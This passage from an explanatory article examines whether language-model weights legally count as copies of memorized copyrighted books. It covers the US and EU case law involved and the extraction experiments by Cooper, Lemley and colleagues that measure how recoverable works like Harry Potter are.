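A problem with Wyczik's test is that normal use depends on the product as well as the weights. Suppose a company adds a filter that stops its chatbot from printing song lyrics. Under the test, the weights might stop being a copy, then become one again when somebody runs them without the filter. The test also has little basis in the text of EU law. Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive covers temporary reproductions in any form and does not mention perception. The directive also has an exception for certain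 transient copies that computers make as part of a technical process. Nobody sees many of these copies, so lawmakers would hardly have needed the exception if a reproduction had to be perceptible in normal use.

### American rulings on the model itself

American plaintiffs first made a broader claim, that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists made this claim about Stable Diffusion, and Judge William Orrick dismissed it in October 2023. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors argued that Meta's LLaMA models were derivative works because they couldn't function without the expression taken from the plaintiffs' books. Judge Vince Chhabria called this "nonsensical" and dismissed the claim a few weeks after Orrick's ruling.

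Lemley and Cooper explain that American courts treat something as a derivative work only if it is substantially similar to the original's protected expression. Learning from a book doesn't make a model similar to it, so training alone doesn't make the model a derivative work. But a plaintiff can still argue that a model contains a particular book it has memorized.

The artists in *Andersen* amended their complaint to emphasize what the model retained. They quoted Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, who said in 2022 that the company had taken 100 terabytes of images and "squished it down to a 2–4 gigabyte file". They used this to suggest that the model contained the images in compressed form. In London, Brox had used much the same difference in size to argue that the model couldn't store its training images. The difference doesn't establish either conclusion for an individual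 picture.

In August 2024 Orrick let the artists pursue their claims that Stability had infringed directly and had induced others to infringe. The direct claims included the theories that the model itself was an infringing copy and that distributing it distributed their works. Orrick reasoned that the claims could proceed at that stage even if the works were in the model as mathematical representations. Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he had to assume that the artists' factual allegations were true, and he made no finding that the model contained their works.

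In June 2025 two judges in the same federal district held that training a language model on books was fair use. One of them, Judge William Alsup, assumed in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books and could reproduce them almost word for word, as the plaintiffs contended. The plaintiffs did not allege that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had ever given users infringing copies. Alsup's ruling suggests that memorization inside a model need not defeat fair use when nothing infringing reaches the public. The ruling is not authority that the models held copies, because Alsup assumed this without deciding it.

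When Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey* two days later, he had evidence that Meta's models would produce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to draw out training data. He ruled for Meta on fair use, while stressing how little evidence the plaintiffs had offered of harm to their market. Lemley and Cooper got a similar result with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff. Meta had trained Llama on the book, but when Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening sentences, it continued with a different story. It did name the main character, who was not in the prompt, so it had evidently learned something about the book even though it did not reproduce the text.

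As of late August 2026, Lemley and Cooper still knew of no American ruling on whether weights are copies.

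## How readily a work must be recoverable before the model counts as a copy

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will find a copy of a work in a model only if extracting the work is "straightforward". Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*, though Meta trained it on both. Lemley formerly represented the defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but had no clients as of July 2026. The test does not wholly favor those defendants, since it would make a Meta model a copy of a best-selling novel still in copyright.

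### Storage and outputs that vary

Lemley and Cooper start from a flaw in the Copyright Act. A copy must be an object in which the work is fixed, but the Act defines a fixed work as one embodied "by or under the authority of the author". On a literal reading, only an authorized copy is a copy, so making a copy could never infringe. Courts have ignored this problem, or perhaps never noticed it. Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges can't rely on the wording alone and may have to consider the law's purpose. The flaw supports that conclusion less than they suggest, because the faulty phrase concerns only who authorized the copy. The part that matters for models, about whether a work can be reproduced from an object, still makes sense.

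They do take one firm requirement from the Act, that the object must actually store the work. Microsoft Word can produce every *Harry Potter* novel, but only if somebody types it in. They judge storage by how much a user has to put in to get the work out. A user can retrieve an ordinary file with just its name, but has to give Word the whole text.

A JPEG stores a picture imperfectly but gives the same result every time. Lemley and Cooper use gardens and video games as examples of things that vary. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), an appeals court held that a garden changes too much to be fixed. They think the court went too far, since people plan gardens from blueprints and get roughly what they planned. In *Stern v. Kaufman* (1982), another appeals court held that a video game's display was fixed even though it changed with the player's moves, because many of the sights and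 sounds recurred in every game.

A harder case is *No Man's Sky*, a game that generates planets, partly at random, as the player reaches them. No court has ruled on whether the game contains a planet before generating it, but Lemley and Cooper expect a court would say it doesn't. The comparison with a generative model is imperfect because nobody had designed the planet beforehand, whereas *Harry Potter* existed before Meta trained its model on it, and the training put information about the book into the weights.

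### Works that come out only occasionally

The hard cases for this test are works that a model produces once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If a prompt yields the work once in 1,000 runs, the other 999 outputs weren't in the model beforehand. Lemley and Cooper ask why the remaining one should be any different, and answer that the memorized text might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 when each of the others has 1 in 100 million. They still tentatively conclude that such a model holds "a set of ingredients" rather than a copy.

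Their comparison with Word supports the opposite conclusion. In the earlier calculation, a model that knew only general English needed about 87 more bits of information to produce a particular 50-token passage. If a model produces that passage once in 1,000 attempts, picking out the right attempt takes only log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits. The weights supply the other 77, so getting the passage from the model is much more like opening a file by name than typing the text into Word.

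But a reader who doesn't own the book can't tell which of the 1,000 outputs is the right one. For a book as long as the first *Harry Potter*, that reader would have to make that choice about 2,000 times. The weights can contain most of the information in a passage even though nobody could practically use the model to read the book.

### The extraction experiments

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks. They picked 100 of the books at random and the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs. The models all date from early 2025 or before.

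Researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 for each correct token. The table shows the share of a book that lies in passages above three higher thresholds, for models trained on Books3.

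| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For random passages from Books3, the rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6%. A developer could truthfully quote that average in court, but it doesn't measure how readily *Harry Potter* is recoverable from the model.

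This is not a practical way to read a book, since the prompts alone make up half of it. The researchers therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* in one go. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a decoding rule that follows several of the most probable continuations at once and keeps the best. From then on, the model worked only from its own output, except that the software added the next chapter heading when the model was about to stop. The result was a 99.2% match for the 304-page book, and most of the differences were in formatting or spelling. Lemley and Cooper also generated hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its first sentence, but the same procedure failed for *Sandman Slim*.

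How much of a book can be extracted from a model depends on how much of its text the user supplies in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A court that asks whether extraction is straightforward will have to decide how much of the book a user may supply.

Counting only exact matches also misses many extractable passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, allowed up to five token changes in each 50-token passage. This raised the share they could extract from 1.42% to 2.57% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an openly released model. Another 1,606 passages, from *The Great Gatsby*, were extractable from Llama 2 70B only with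 small changes, such as a space beside a dash. A court wouldn't excuse copying because of a misplaced space, so counts that allow small changes are closer to the legal test for copying.

Lemley and Cooper report that beam search can often recover a near-exact passage in one attempt, even when sampling would produce the exact text only once in 1,000 attempts. A work could therefore go from hard to easy to extract when someone changes the decoding method, even though the model's weights stay the same.

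Researchers have also extracted long passages of copyrighted books from commercial chatbots.

### What counts as good evidence

A claimant has to show that the matching text came from memorization and isn't just predictable English. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compare training text with similar text the model can't have seen. They prompted OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after. The model got the next ten tokens exactly right for 7.5% of the older passages, but also for about 1.8% of the newer ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore not evidence of memorization. When the model had to match the next 50 tokens instead of ten, the rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%.

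Research on memorization usually counts only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper's *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticizes a paper that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. That paper's main measure counted matches as short as five words, and the prompts may have supplied some of those words. The paper also had no comparison with books published after the models' training. Cooper accepts that its longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine. But the 85–90% figure comes from scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without the book, so it doesn't show that a model can replace the book. Prospective plaintiffs had already asked Cooper about citing the paper in court.

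There may be good evidence that a model has memorized a passage even when the passage is very hard to extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 68.5% of the novel a higher probability than it gave any original passage in the later book. The researchers call all of this text memorized, although they could expect to extract only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The least probable of the memorized passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. They therefore use "extractable memorization" only for text that passes the comparison and that someone could obtain within a realistic number of attempts.

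This two-part definition suits the legal test well, but the same small group produced both. Cooper was lead author on all these experiments, co-wrote the legal article, and worked until December 2025 for Microsoft, a defendant in the *Times* case. The group has published its code for the book experiments, so other researchers can check them.

### How many attempts are too many

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing the text. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one match is:

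1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GEMA's evidence against Suno included a prompt repeated 176 times, so the table uses that number of attempts.

| Chance per attempt | Chance of a match within 176 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | nearly 100% | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 83% | 299 |
| 1 in 176 | 63% | 526 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 2,995 |

A single match in 176 attempts is not enough to establish the underlying rate, which could be 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,000 if the claimant was lucky. A court should therefore ask for every attempt, including the failures, and for any other prompts the claimant tried and abandoned.

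Lemley and Cooper give no number for "straightforward". They would consider the model a copy if one short prompt produced the book, but doubt that it is one if this takes hundreds or thousands of attempts. But the number of attempts alone is a poor measure of effort. Few people would type the same prompt 299 times, but a short program could. An output that is rare for any one user can also appear often across a popular service. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a million users entered the opening of a passage that the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing, about 1,000 of them would get the rest. A better test would be whether someone without the book could get a substantial part of it and know that they had.

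In an American lawsuit the copyright owner has to prove copying, so would presumably also have to prove that extraction is straightforward. Anyone can test an openly released model, but the book experiments took 394 days of computing time on graphics processors. The owner of a book in a closed model may see only what the service returns, unless a court orders the developer to give access. A failed attempt also proves little, because a later method may succeed. Because a result for one author's work doesn't show whether a model has memorized another's, Cooper and colleagues think class actions are a bad fit for claims about memorization.

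An output filter would leave any copy in the weights, but Lemley and Cooper suggest that it might still help the developer. American courts disregard trivial copying, and they decide whether copying is trivial partly by how noticeable the copied work is, as when a picture appears out of focus in the background of a film. A copy that no user can reach might be trivial in the same sense. Lemley and Cooper concede that this would extend the law and cite a study of past cases in which such arguments usually failed.

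### What follows if the model is a copy

A developer that openly releases a model's weights would be distributing a copy of every work the model contains. People downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 105,029 times from the website Hugging Face in May 2025, according to Cooper and colleagues, and each download could count as an infringing distribution of *Harry Potter*. Statutory damages, which an owner can claim without proving a loss, go up to $150,000 per work. Because that limit applies to each work, not each download, 1,000 memorized books would expose Meta to at most $150 million in statutory damages, though actual damages could be higher.

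A company that keeps its model on its own servers also copies the weights, and each copy might infringe, but the company doesn't distribute those copies to the public. It would therefore probably face smaller claims than the developer of an open model that had memorized the same books.

The copy in the model might still be fair use. Lemley and Cooper think many of the arguments that succeeded in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* also apply to the weights if the model never outputs the memorized text. Those arguments are weaker when the model is itself a commercial product, because the Supreme Court gave more weight to commercial purpose in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023).

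Cooper and colleagues see a further difficulty in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), which held that Google's scanning of books for its search service was fair use. The plaintiffs warned that hackers might steal the scans, and the court rejected that argument. With an openly released model, people already have the weights and don't need to hack anything. But Cooper and colleagues doubt that many people would extract a novel from a model to read it when there are easier ways to pirate it, so the harm to sales would be limited.

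A court could also order a developer to stop distributing the model. Lemley and Cooper think there are good reasons not to order its destruction, and a model that has memorized a few hundred books also has many lawful uses. A narrower order to remove one book would in practice mean retraining the model, which is expensive and would not affect copies that people have already downloaded. A developer also can't easily license only the memorized works, because identifying them would require testing every work in the training data, which would take too much computing power.

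### Changing the law

Lemley and Cooper are unhappy with the result they predict. A model's legal status would depend on the particular book and on the current state of extraction research, so a developer could release a model that seemed lawful and learn otherwise when somebody published a better method. They also see no good reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones. They would still prefer that Congress delete "reproduced" from the definition of a copy, leaving authors to sue over outputs, but they worry that industry lobbyists would use the opportunity to make the Act worse. Courts might reach the same result without Congress by building on streaming cases, in which appeals courts held that a few seconds of video in a computer's memory is too brief to be a copy. That would stretch those cases considerably, since a model's weights can last for years.

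Cooper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could protect models from being treated as unlawful copies, but give less protection to developers who made choices known to increase memorization, such as deliberately duplicating particular books in the training data. This would give every developer a reason to reduce memorization, whereas under a rule based only on outputs, a company with a closed model could leave the weights unchanged and rely on a filter.
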